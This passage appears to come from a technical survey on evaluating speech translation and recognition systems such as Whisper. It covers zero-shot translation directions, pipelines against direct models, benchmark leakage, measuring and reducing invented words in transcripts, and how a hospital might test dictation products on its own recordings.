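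Papi and colleagues conclude that the metrics are reliable enough to compare whole systems, and that the human scores closely mirror the automatic ones. This is less clear for translation out of English. On the dataset the raters used, the three systems averaged 87.4, 86.4 and 85.0 on xCOMET, but their average human scores were in the reverse order, at 75.1, 76.7 and 77.4. The gaps are small and the automatic averages may cover more languages, so this doesn't prove that the metric is wrong, but a lead of a point or two in xCOMET is weak evidence that a system is better.

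Human raters can make mistakes too. A bilingual rater without medical training may accept a wrong drug name that sounds plausible, and any rater may mishear a noisy recording. For specialist speech, it is probably safer to use raters who know the subject and give them a checked transcript along with the audio.

### Whisper's result in 2022

Whisper set its translation record on CoVoST2, a dataset of Common Voice recordings with professional translations. The dataset covers translation from 21 languages into English. The table compares Whisper's BLEU scores with those of the two best earlier systems, which were trained on CoVoST2's training portion. It groups languages by how much training data they have.

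| System | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | All 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 36.2 | 32.6 | 25.2 | 29.1 |
| Maestro | 38.2 | 31.3 | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| mSLAM | 37.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 24.8 |

Whisper trailed both systems on the high-resource languages. Its overall lead of 3.9 points over Maestro comes almost entirely from the low-resource languages, which make up 12 of the 21 and so carry the most weight in the average. Maestro would be slightly better for translating French or German, at least on recordings like these.

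Whether a language is "low-resource" also depends on the dataset. CoVoST2 has very little training data for Japanese, for example, but the web has plenty, and Radford and colleagues collected their 68,000 hours of translation examples from the web.

### Why training hours predicted translation poorly

Radford and colleagues also tested translation on FLEURS, a dataset in which people read the same sentences in 102 languages. It was designed for speech recognition, but because the sentences match, the English transcripts can serve as reference translations for the other languages.

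The amount of training data in a language predicted recognition accuracy well. The squared correlation (R²) between the logarithm of a language's training hours and the logarithm of its WER was 0.83. For translation, the squared correlation between training hours and BLEU was only 0.24.

Part of the reason is how the developers sorted their data. One program identified the language of the audio and another the language of the text. If the languages matched, the recording became a recognition example. If they didn't match and the text was in English, it became a translation example. The developers left out recordings with any other mismatch.

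A recording counted as recognition data if two programs agreed on the language and as translation data if they disagreed. The programs could disagree because the captions were a real translation or because one program had made a mistake. For example, when the audio program mislabeled an English recording with English captions as Welsh, the recording counted as an example of Welsh-to-English translation.

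Most of the 9,000 supposed hours of Welsh translation data in Whisper's training set came from English speech mislabelled as Welsh. On paper, Welsh had the fourth-largest amount of translation data of any language, more than French, Spanish or Russian, but Whisper scored only 13 BLEU on it. Half of 9,000 hours is about 1% of the English speech in Whisper's training data, so a small error rate in identifying English could produce more mislabelled audio than there is real data for a smaller language.

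Radford and colleagues suspect that such errors are only part of the explanation. Training data in one language may also improve translation from others. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2024), Whisper scored 27.9 BLEU on FLEURS recordings in Asturian, a language of northern Spain that it doesn't officially support. Asturian resembles Spanish, for which Whisper had plenty of data. If Whisper can translate a language that well without any hours of training data labelled as that language, the number of hours can't be a very good predictor of the score.

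### Translating in a new direction

Whisper's developers trained it to translate only into English, so translating out of English tests its zero-shot ability in a direction it wasn't trained on. Peng, Yan and colleagues tried this in *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2023). They had noticed that when they gave Whisper conversations that mixed Mandarin and English, it sometimes translated the English words into Mandarin instead of transcribing them.

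The researchers had more success requesting Russian translations with Whisper's transcription marker than with its translation marker. They combined the transcription marker with the marker for Russian, in effect telling the model that an English recording was in Russian and requesting a transcript. The translation marker is the more obvious choice, but with it Whisper wrote only English, whatever language they chose. The table shows BLEU scores for English recordings.

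| System | Into German | Into Russian | Into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, translation marker | 0.4 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Whisper, transcription marker | 18.1 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Direct model trained for the task | 27.2 | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| Model built on wav2vec 2.0 and mBART, trained for the task | 32.4 | 20.0 | 23.1 |

With the transcription marker, Whisper beat one of the trained models in French but scored well below the stronger one in every language. The researchers limited which tokens Whisper could output, for example to Cyrillic letters for Russian. This prevents some output in the wrong language and probably explains why Whisper scored 8.8 in Russian even with the translation marker. A user who changed the marker without limiting the tokens would probably see worse results.

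Whisper's training data may also have included examples in these directions. If the sorting software mistook an English recording with Russian captions for Russian speech, the pair would have entered the training data as a Russian transcript. The Welsh case shows that such mistakes happened on a large scale in at least one language. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how many accidental translations of English the data contained.

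Ma and colleagues tested translation into Chinese from four languages, then trained Whisper's decoder on 428 hours of English speech with Chinese translations. The table gives BLEU and COMET scores on FLEURS, with COMET on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Spoken language | Translation marker | Transcription marker | After training on English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 / 58.8 | 10.3 / 66.3 | 29.1 / 78.4 |
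| French | 0.9 / 56.2 | 15.7 / 66.7 | 23.0 / 74.1 |
| German | 1.0 / 57.2 | 16.8 / 67.1 | 24.0 / 74.7 |
| Japanese | 1.0 / 59.3 | 15.9 / 70.7 | 19.2 / 74.7 |

The extra training included English speech but no French, German or Japanese, so the last column is still a zero-shot test only for those three languages. Their scores rose by 5.9 BLEU on average, so what the decoder learned from English recordings carried over to other languages. The training also made Whisper worse at translating into English.

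Scores depend on the dataset as well as the direction. With the transcription marker, English-to-Chinese translation scored 10.3 on FLEURS but 3.8 on CoVoST2. One test set is therefore not enough to show how well a model translates in a new direction.

#### Output in the wrong language

The first column of scores is for output that Whisper wrote in English when the researchers wanted Chinese. BLEU correctly drops almost to zero, but COMET is still 58.8 for English speech, only 7.5 points below the score for Whisper's attempts at Chinese. Someone who looked only at COMET could mistake the output for a mediocre translation.

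Papi and colleagues run language identification software on every translation and give the worst possible score to any in the wrong language. With this penalty, a system that translates everything poorly can get the same average as one that translates well but sometimes outputs English. These problems need different fixes, so a tester should also report the share of outputs in the wrong language.

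#### Languages the model doesn't support

A new translation direction can also start from a language the model doesn't support. Ma and colleagues tested Whisper on six such languages, each time using the marker of a related language that it does support. The table shows how well Whisper transcribed each language and translated it into English.

| Language | Marker used | WER (%) | BLEU into English |
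|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Verdean Creole | Portuguese | 89.5 | 32.6 |
| Asturian | Spanish | 47.8 | 27.9 |
| Cebuano | English | 98.1 | 10.0 |
| Kyrgyz | Russian | 103.2 | 4.2 |
| Irish | English | 105.9 | 2.6 |
| Sorani Kurdish | Persian | 107.1 | 1.9 |

Whisper got nearly every word of Cape Verdean Creole wrong when transcribing it, but translated it better than any of the other languages. The creole takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese, so a transcript in Portuguese spelling could have a high WER even if the model recognized many of the words. A high WER therefore doesn't rule out useful translation, and success with a close relative of a supported language doesn't mean a model can translate any language. *Learn and Don't Forget* (2024) found a similar pattern with the newer Whisper large-v3, which scored 27.6 BLEU on Asturian and 8.8 on Cebuano.

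Ma and colleagues suggest that this works because Whisper's encoder produces similar features for sentences with the same meaning, whatever the language. To test this, they used the features of a recording in one language to search for the same sentence in another. For French recordings, the closest English recording was the correct match 73% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. For Chinese recordings, it was correct 27% of the time. Names and related words sound alike in French and English, which could explain some of the difference. But the Chinese result is far above chance, so the features probably capture some meaning.

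### Direct translation and pipelines

Whisper translates speech directly, without writing a transcript first. The alternative is a pipeline, also called a cascade, in which one model transcribes the speech and another translates the text. A pipeline can handle a translation direction with no speech translation data if a recognizer supports the spoken language and a text translator supports the pair. Any claim about direct zero-shot translation should include a comparison with a pipeline, because a pipeline may solve the same problem with existing models.

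The main weakness of a pipeline is that the translator has only the recognizer's text and can't check it against the recording. If a patient says "I can't take penicillin" and the recognizer writes "I can take penicillin", the translator will produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. It may repair an obvious mistake, such as a nonsense word, but it will usually miss one that makes sense.

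A transcript also leaves out how the words were spoken. "You're coming" and "You're coming?" differ only in intonation, so if the recognizer omits the question mark, the translator will probably produce a statement. A direct model could use the intonation, but it has to learn from recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer than transcribed speech or translated text.

Testers can find out which stage causes the errors by translating both the automatic transcript and a correct one. If only the translation of the automatic transcript is poor, the recognizer is the problem. If both translations are poor, a better recognizer won't help much.

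Replacing one stage at a time can also show which stage causes the errors. Papi and colleagues combined several recognizers with several language models and scored the translations with xCOMET. With the language model Aya as translator, Whisper and Meta's Seamless both scored 93.2 when translating out of English on FLEURS, which contains clean read sentences. On YouTube clips with background noise, Whisper and Aya scored 66.2, but Seamless and Aya scored 36.6. The translator was the same, so the difference comes from the transcripts. The clips last 30 to 50 seconds, so Seamless may have had trouble with their length as well as the noise.

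Other errors come from the translator. On sentences that test whether a system correctly translates the gender of people in various occupations, Whisper with the language model Gemma 3 was more accurate for men than for women, with a relative gap of 26%. With Tower+, a language model specialized in translation, the gap was 4% in favor of women.

### Pipelines against newer direct models

Papi and colleagues compared 22 systems on 16 datasets. The systems were 4 speech models that translate directly, 12 pipelines and 6 speech LLMs (large language models that take audio as input), all with fewer than 32 billion parameters. The table shows xCOMET scores for translation out of English. EuroParl-ST contains speeches in the European Parliament, and WMT contains the YouTube clips.

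| System | Type | FLEURS | CoVoST2 | EuroParl-ST | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless | Direct speech model | 88.6 | 87.4 | 77.1 | 26.6 |
| Seamless and Aya | Pipeline | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| Whisper and Aya | Pipeline | 93.2 | 84.5 | 91.4 | 66.2 |
| Voxtral | Speech LLM | 94.7 | 85.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech LLM | 94.4 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 66.3 |

They conclude that pipelines remain the most reliable choice overall, although the best speech LLMs match or beat them in several settings. The table supports the second claim better than the first, since Qwen3-Omni is at or near the top on every dataset. A stronger argument for pipelines is that the other speech LLMs did much worse. Phi-4-Multimodal, for example, scored 71.0 on FLEURS.

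Comparing systems with the same language model is a fairer test of the direct and pipeline designs. Qwen3-Omni, which translates speech directly, scored 94.4 on FLEURS and 66.3 on WMT, compared with 92.7 and 65.0 for a pipeline of Whisper and Qwen3. The direct design has a small advantage on both, but Qwen3-Omni also had additional training on speech. On CoVoST2, a pipeline of Seamless and Qwen3 scored higher than Qwen3-Omni, at 88.3 to 87.7.

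#### Noise, accents and terms

For the noise test, Papi and colleagues added to FLEURS either the chatter of many voices or other background sounds. Chatter lowered every system's score by at least 38%. All but one of the speech LLMs were at least as robust as the pipelines and direct speech models. When the researchers read the output, they found that the recognizers in the pipelines often invented text when the audio was noisy, and that the language models passed this text on or made it worse.

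The accent results are harder to interpret because a system that translates standard Mandarin badly has less room to drop on regional Chinese dialects. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the scores themselves are high. Whisper paired with Aya scored 39% lower on the dialects than on standard Mandarin, while Whisper translating on its own scored only 5% lower. OWSM had the smallest gap, 2%, but it was the weakest direct speech model on most of the other tests.

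To test specialist language, the researchers used parliamentary speeches in which people had marked the terms, and counted how many terms appeared in the translation exactly as in the reference. Seamless got 71% right, Whisper and Aya 79%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model they tested on some of the datasets, 82%. Exact matching counts valid alternatives as errors, so the true figures are probably higher. But parliamentary terms are likely to be more common in training data than drug names or part numbers, so results could be worse in a hospital.

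Pipelines did better than most direct systems on emotional speech, even though their translators have no access to tone of voice. The metric may explain this, since it compares the translation with written text and so doesn't reward conveying what only the speaker's tone expressed. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) argues more generally for using the recording in evaluation. Until metrics do that reliably, we can't tell from results like these whether direct models make better use of tone.

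#### Results from IWSLT

The same annual competition also compares complete translation systems. *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from 32 teams. According to Papi and colleagues, pipelines again outperformed direct models in the 2024 and 2025 rounds, especially pipelines that combined a strong recognizer with a large language model.

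Teams have chosen different systems. In *NAIST Offline Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2025*, Faradishi Widiaputri (2025) found that Whisper and a language model translated well together without extra training, but the team submitted two direct models. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) describes a 2026 entry from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that transcribes English speech and then translates the text into German, Italian or Chinese.

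The test material has become more varied. IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026) includes TV series, scientific talks, business news, YouTube videos and two-person call center conversations, and also accented speech for translation into German. It ranks systems by COMET and adds human ratings of each team's best entry. Entrants are not allowed to build a separate system for each kind of recording, so the results are more relevant to users with varied material.

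A new track also withholds the language of the recording, which may be Czech, German or English. A test that always supplies the correct language would miss cases where the model misidentifies it, which can ruin the output. Whisper's WER on English sentences from Singaporean and Malaysian speakers was 34% when Peng and colleagues set the language to English, but 86% when the model had to choose between English and Mandarin.

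### FLEURS and public translation benchmarks

FLEURS takes its sentences from FLoRes-101, a public benchmark for text translation. A speech LLM that has never trained on FLEURS audio could still have learned some of the answers, because the language model inside it may have trained on the same sentences and their translations. A pipeline's text translator may have trained on them too. Whisper was less exposed because it trained on audio paired with text rather than on large collections of text alone.

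Such leaks can raise BLEU substantially, as the section on benchmark optimization described, but their effect on FLEURS scores is unknown. In the table above, the pipeline of Whisper and Aya beats Seamless by 4.6 points on FLEURS but trails it by 2.9 on CoVoST2. Leaked sentences could produce this difference, but the pipeline's lead is even larger on the parliamentary speeches, so the pattern isn't clear evidence of leakage.

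Scoring without references reduces the advantage of reproducing the reference's exact wording, but a memorized translation is usually good and will still score well. Adding noise doesn't solve the problem either, because the sentences stay the same. A language model that has memorized a sentence could complete it from the few words that remain audible, so a noisy version of FLEURS may overstate how well a system handles noise in new material.

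The sentences also favor translation into English, because translators produced the versions in other languages from English originals. Translating them back into English is probably easier than translating something a person first said in Korean or Welsh.

A tester can check for these effects by having bilingual speakers write and record new sentences on similar subjects, then comparing the scores with those on FLEURS. If one system's score drops much more than the others', it may have learned the benchmark's sentences. Recordings of spontaneous speech in the source language would be a harder test, and closer to what most users need.

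## Measuring words the model invents

When Papi and colleagues added noise to their test recordings, the recognizers in the translation pipelines often produced sentences that nobody had said. Researchers call this hallucination. It is uncommon on clear speech, but it can do more harm than a garbled word because the reader has no reason to doubt an invented sentence.

### What counts as invented text

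Invented text is fluent output that corresponds to nothing said in the recording. A misheard word, by contrast, resembles what the speaker said, as when "the sky" becomes "this guy". *MondegreensEval* tests for mishearing with 190 pairs of phrases that sound almost the same, to find when a model's word probabilities override unclear audio.

In a loop, the model repeats words that the speaker may have said only once, as in "City of New York City of New York". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) counts loops as inventions, but *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) labels them separately, so rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

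A model can also fill a gap in the audio with a plausible word, as some did when numbers in benchmark clips were silenced. That word may be the one the speaker said, even though the recording no longer contains it.

WER can't distinguish invented words from harmless slips. Suppose a patient says the 15-word sentence "I fell on the stairs last night and my wrist has been hurting since then."

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
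|---|---|---|
| I fell on stairs last night and my wrist is hurting since then | 2 deletions, 1 substitution | 20% |
| I fell on the stairs last night and my wrist has been hurting since then he pushed me | 3 insertions | 20% |

The first transcript is clumsy, but the second contains an accusation of assault. Counting insertions separately would distinguish the two, but it can miss invented words that replace real speech. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the speaker says "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper outputs "Thank you". WER counts this as two substitutions and a deletion, with no insertions.

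### Why models invent text

During silence, the audio gives the decoder almost no information, so its learned word probabilities largely determine the output. To write nothing, the decoder has to choose the end-of-text token immediately. If it writes "thank" instead, "you" becomes very likely, and a fluent sentence can follow.

The invented phrases suggest that video captions are partly responsible for the problem. When Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on sounds without speech, "thank you" made up 25% of the invented output and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Credits for subtitle writers also appeared. Captions like these often accompany music or silence, so a model trained on them learns to write words that nobody says. The evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI hasn't released the training data.

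Datasets that contain only speech give a model few chances to learn when to write nothing, and they are poor tests of whether it invents words. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) searched several collections for clips on which Whisper looped or wrote words where a speech detector found no speech. The share of such clips was 54.7% in AudioSet, which has uncut YouTube audio, but 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which takes podcasts and YouTube videos and keeps the parts with speech.

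Long stretches without speech make inventions more likely. Barański and colleagues took 80 clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected loops or known invented phrases in 0.3% of transcripts with one second of added sound and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments, and a long addition can leave one of them with no speech. Inventions are also common in very short clips. On sounds with no speech, Whisper wrote words for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of 30-second clips.

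### Careless Whisper and later findings

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *Careless Whisper*. They used interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023 they sent 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, to OpenAI's Whisper service. Invented words often changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose transcripts differed between runs and were longer than the reference, then checked those by hand.

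The model invented words in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the others. Pauses and other non-vocal sound filled 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others. But within the aphasia group, the non-vocal share was 42.4% for segments with inventions and 40.6% for the rest, so pauses alone don't predict inventions well.

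The method misses any invention that is identical in both runs, so 1.4% is probably too low. In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced inventions. OpenAI had updated Whisper by then, but segments with unstable transcripts would probably have done somewhat better on a new run anyway.

Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. This was a weak test because they had selected segments on which Whisper failed, and the other systems could have failed on different ones.

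Later work found that other developers' models also invent words. Barański and colleagues ran seven models, three of them from NVIDIA, on recordings of financial calls. They kept 3,611 clips on which the transcripts disagreed most, and ten annotators listened to the audio and marked the invented words. The rates of invention were 23.8% for Whisper large-v3, 33.6% for NVIDIA's Canary-1B and 33.7% for its Parakeet v2.

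These rates are high because the clips are unusually hard. Even if Whisper large-v3 had invented nothing in the other clips, its rate over the whole collection of 57,390 would still be 1.5%. Most inventions were much shorter than those in *Careless Whisper*. On average, a model's ten most common invented phrases, such as "you" and "okay", accounted for 55% of its inventions.

### Inventions and distribution shift

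Atwany and colleagues measured how much more often speech models invent words on unfamiliar recordings. They ran models on up to 1,000 clips from each of several datasets and asked GPT-4o mini, a language model, to compare each transcript with its reference. Their hallucination error rate is the share of clips that GPT-4o mini marked as containing invented words. The table gives WER and hallucination error rate, both in percent.

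| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 0.7 | 6.5 / 0.0 |
| Financial calls | 3.4 / 0.4 | 4.6 / 2.7 | 19.6 / 1.0 |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2 / 4.5 | 25.5 / 22.8 | 47.9 / 13.7 |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8 / 15.4 | 35.3 / 37.1 | 32.6 / 14.8 |
| Meetings | 23.4 / 10.1 | 35.7 / 14.9 | 53.0 / 22.7 |

Whisper has almost the same WER on consultations and court recordings, but its invention rate is more than three times as high on the court recordings.

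To measure distribution shift, the researchers compared a network's average internal features for audiobooks with its average features for each of the other datasets. The invention rate rose as this difference grew, with a correlation of 0.91. WER rose almost as regularly, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliar recordings increase inventions in particular rather than errors in general.

The judge may also count bad mishearings as inventions, since it compares two texts without the audio. In one medical example, "probably i i had asthma" became "What about Erasmus?". Both the judge and a human rater labelled this an invention, although "Erasmus" sounds rather like "asthma".

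### The SHALLOW benchmark

Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, propose four scores in place of a single error rate. Their benchmark, SHALLOW, scores added or changed words (lexical), differences in sound (phonetic), grammar and sentence structure (morphological), and changes in meaning (semantic). The lexical score gives most weight to insertions:

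lexical score = 0.5 · i + 0.3 · s + 0.2 · d

where i, s and d are the shares of inserted, substituted and deleted words. The semantic score compares short phrases and whole sentences with the help of language models. The table shows three examples that GPT-4o wrote to test the scores, all on a scale where 100 means 100%.

| Reference | Output | WER | Lexical | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are playing chess outside | They are playing chess outside with magical stones | 60 | 19 | 29 |
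| They joined us for dinner | They came over to eat with us | 120 | 38 | 17 |
| He painted the fence | He destroyed the fence | 25 | 8 | 66 |

The lexical score is twice as high for a harmless paraphrase as for the invented stones. The semantic score is correctly higher for the invented stones than for the paraphrase, but it is highest for a single wrong word. SHALLOW covers many kinds of error besides invented text, and none of its scores measures invented text alone.

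It is more useful for comparing kinds of error. Phi-4-Multimodal had the lowest average WER of 12 models, but Qwen2.5-Omni had lower lexical and semantic scores. The four scores move together when WER is between 10% and 30% but diverge as it increases, so they add the most information on difficult recordings. The published semantic score works only in English, but *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) replaces the score's language models with multilingual ones.

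### Silence and non-speech sound

If a recording contains no speech, any words in the transcript are invented, so testers don't need a judge to identify them. Testers count the clips for which the model outputs words. They can't use word error rate (WER), because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero.

Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 40.3% of the 301,317 recordings of silence, noise and everyday sounds that Barański and colleagues gave it. Zolkepli found higher rates for the same model, with 61.9% on quiet room noise, 89.9% on other sounds and 97.0% on music, though some of the music may contain singing. Settings probably explain part of the difference. OpenAI's program can discard segments that are probably silent, and some faster programs for running Whisper leave that step out. The rates also depend on what counts as output, because Whisper wrote at least a full stop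 for every one of Zolkepli's clips.

Newer systems also fail this test. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech and not the Whisper model, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text on 25.2% of noise-only files and FunASR on 29.3%. The paper's own model produced text on 4.5%.

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* reports a single WER across clips without speech, very short clips and clips with long pauses. Phi-4-Multimodal scored 122%, which is possible only with many inserted words. GPT-4o Transcribe's 34% could come mostly from mishearing the short clips.

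### Detecting inventions in real speech

Listening to the audio is the most reliable method. Barański and colleagues had two people check each clip and a third settle disagreements. The first two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.87). Listening also revealed many errors in the reference transcripts, which would have misled anyone who compared only texts. But it is slow and can't settle every case, since 14% of the clips were too unclear to transcribe.

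A language model can compare thousands of transcripts with their references, but it makes many mistakes. In tests by Atwany and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had an agreement score of 0.60 with a human rater, compared with 0.71 between two people. Its score with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 0.78, so two automatic judges that agree may be making the same mistakes.

Another approach flags transcripts that read fluently but are far from the reference in meaning, which should exclude garbled mishearings. Atwany and colleagues tried such a rule with fixed thresholds for WER, similarity of meaning and fluency, and its agreement with people was 0.00. It even missed a case where the model wrote "Thank you" when the speaker had said "ripped ocean jumper". Fluency is a weak clue because correct transcripts are fluent too.

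Output length can reveal inventions without a reference transcript. If a two-second clip produces 200 characters, no one could have said that much in the time. Checking length catches loops and long inventions, but misses a "thank you" transcribed from five seconds of silence. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found that ranking transcripts by characters per second placed an invention above a clean transcript about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

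They also compared detectors on Whisper large-v3's transcripts of the financial calls. Here precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain an invention, and recall is the share of inventions that a detector flags.

| Detector | Needs a reference | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | Yes | 30.1 | 62.6 |
| Classifier trained on text measures | Yes | 54.4 | 74.1 |
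| Classifier trained on Whisper's internal features | No | 58.1 | 66.7 |
| Both classifiers combined | Yes | 71.0 | 65.7 |

A newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did better than GPT-4o mini, especially when given a list of Whisper's usual inventions and some examples, but it still did worse than the text classifier. Nearly all the inventions that every type of detector missed were single words such as "was".

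Precision would be much lower where inventions are rare. The published figures imply that the combined detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean transcripts. If one clip in 100 contained an invention, only about one flag in eight would be correct. Easier recordings might cause fewer false alarms, but someone would still have to listen to the flagged clips.

### Remedies that also delete speech

The usual remedy is to run a speech detector first and send the recognizer only the parts that contain speech. Barański and colleagues tested this on clear speech with other sounds before or after it. Without a detector, Whisper's WER was 105%. The Silero detector lowered it to 8.0%, but the WebRTC detector lowered it only to 68%.

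Whisper had transcribed the original speech perfectly, and only 0.2% of transcripts made with Silero contained detectable invented words. Much of the remaining 8% therefore probably comes from speech that the detector cut off or joined badly, and quiet speakers would presumably lose more of their speech.

One way to remove inventions is to delete any phrase in the finished transcript that is on a list of known inventions. The researchers left "thank you", the most common invention, off their list because people often say it, so this step can't remove it. They report that no inventions remained afterward, but they used the same list to detect inventions, so the count had to be zero. The fall in WER to 17% is better evidence.

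Confidence thresholds discard segments that the model transcribed with low probability or that probably contain no speech. Jasiński and colleagues found that Whisper's confidence values hardly distinguish inventions from other errors in poor audio. A threshold strict enough to remove most inventions is therefore likely to delete faint but real speech. A fair test reports both effects:

invention rate = clips without speech that produce words / all clips without speech

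deletion rate = spoken words missing from the transcript / all spoken words

Retraining has the same trade-off. Zolkepli trained Whisper large-v3 on sounds paired with empty transcripts, and in some versions added synthetic recordings of phrases the model tends to invent. These recordings teach the model to write "thanks for watching" when someone actually says it. The table compares two versions trained with and without the recordings, with all other training settings the same.

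| Model | Clips without speech that produced words (%) | Spoken phrases recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper large-v3 | 99.9 | 69.8 |
| Retrained without spoken phrases | 15.0 | 51.1 |
| Retrained with spoken phrases | 47.8 | 82.7 |

A test using only silence would favor the second model, even though it misses almost half of the spoken phrases. Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words in 31 of 33 such comparisons, but the pair in the table is one of the two exceptions. Zolkepli still calls the third model the best overall.

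The first column overstates how often the original model fails, because Zolkepli collected these clips by looking for its failures. A speech detector decided which clips contained no speech, so some words counted as invented could be correct transcripts of faint voices. The gain in recovered phrases may be smaller on real speech, because the training phrases and the test both used synthetic voices. Both retrained versions also did worse than the original on a test of 58 languages.

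Other researchers change the network more selectively. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) adjusted Whisper large-v3's internal features while it ran. This cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small rise in WER on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy, although an average WER could hide a few deleted quiet sentences.

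## Testing a model on the domain where it will be used

Published error rates don't reliably predict how a product will perform in a particular workplace. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, found word error rates of 7.4% for general dictation, about 25% in mental health care, 71% in emergency department notes and up to 98% in nursing documentation. The studies used different systems and recordings, so a hospital can't use these figures to estimate the error rate on its own wards.

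Suppose a hospital wants a dictation system for its clinics, wards and emergency department. Doctors will speak their notes into a desk microphone or a phone, check the text and save it in the patient's record. The hospital has shortlisted two products, A and B, and wants to test both on its own recordings.

### Deciding which errors matter most

The hospital starts by asking doctors, nurses and pharmacists which mistakes could harm a patient. Obvious candidates include a wrong dose, a missing "no", "left" for "right", and findings that nobody dictated. The most serious errors change the meaning in a way that a doctor checking the text might miss.

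Minor errors also take time to correct. A doctor who dictates 3,000 words a day at a WER of 10% has about 300 errors to fix, which takes 25 minutes at five seconds each.

The hospital also has to decide which text to score. Some products summarize the transcript in a note, and a more accurate transcript doesn't guarantee a more accurate note. In the simulated appointments in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, one platform averaged 6.3 transcript errors per case and another 20.9, but their notes had almost the same error rate (23.2% and 22.1%). Most of the errors in the notes were omissions. The hospital in this example scores the transcript because that is what its doctors will receive.

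### Collecting recordings

The hospital collects 300 recordings of about 200 words each, roughly eight hours of speech. Sixty doctors, 20 from each of the three departments, contribute five recordings each.

The recordings should be notes that doctors dictate at work, because people speak more tidily when they are recording for a test. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial recognizers on 50 real call center conversations from five kinds of business. The most accurate recognizer had a WER of 13.7% on one kind of insurance call and 21.0% on travel bookings. Each of these figures probably comes from only about ten conversations, so part of the gap could be chance.

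Szymański and colleagues also point out that people simplify their speech when they know they are talking to a machine. If its doctors now dictate for human typists, the hospital's recordings may be somewhat harder to transcribe than the speech the new system will receive.

The test recordings should be a random sample from each department, taken over several weeks that include nights and weekends. If doctors choose their own recordings, they will probably leave out those with background alarms or several false starts.

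For each recording, staff note the site, the device, the doctor's accent and the noise level. A rough scale is enough for noise. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025) had staff rate the clarity of each recording as low, medium or high.

Two sites, two devices, three accent groups and three noise levels make 36 combinations, which leaves about eight recordings for each. Collecting a set number for every combination isn't practical, so the hospital sets numbers only by department and checks that no site, device or group of speakers is nearly absent.

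The emergency department supplies a third of the test recordings but perhaps a tenth of the hospital's dictation. An overall WER therefore has to weight each department by its share of the words dictated in real use, as in the earlier call center example.

#### Consent

Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that health organizations in England don't need explicit consent to use ambient scribes in a patient's own care, although they must be open about using them. Comparing products is a different purpose, so a hospital shouldn't assume the same rule covers its test. The safest course is to ask for consent from the doctors and any patients whose voices are audible, and to tell them which companies will process the recordings.

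People who refuse to be recorded may differ from those who agree. If doctors who are self-conscious about their accents tend to refuse, the test will make both products look better than they are. The hospital should forbid the suppliers from keeping the recordings or training on them, because otherwise it can't reuse them in later tests.

### Making the reference transcripts

Before anyone transcribes, the hospital writes rules for cases that careful transcribers would handle differently. When a doctor says "full stop" or "new paragraph", the reference transcript could contain those words or the punctuation mark or paragraph break itself. When a doctor says "five, no, ten milligrams", it could include the whole correction or only the final dose. The rules also need to cover abbreviations, unclear words and other people's voices.

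Two people then transcribe every recording independently. They shouldn't start from a machine transcript, even though it would save time, because they might accept its mistakes, and that would favor the system that produced it.

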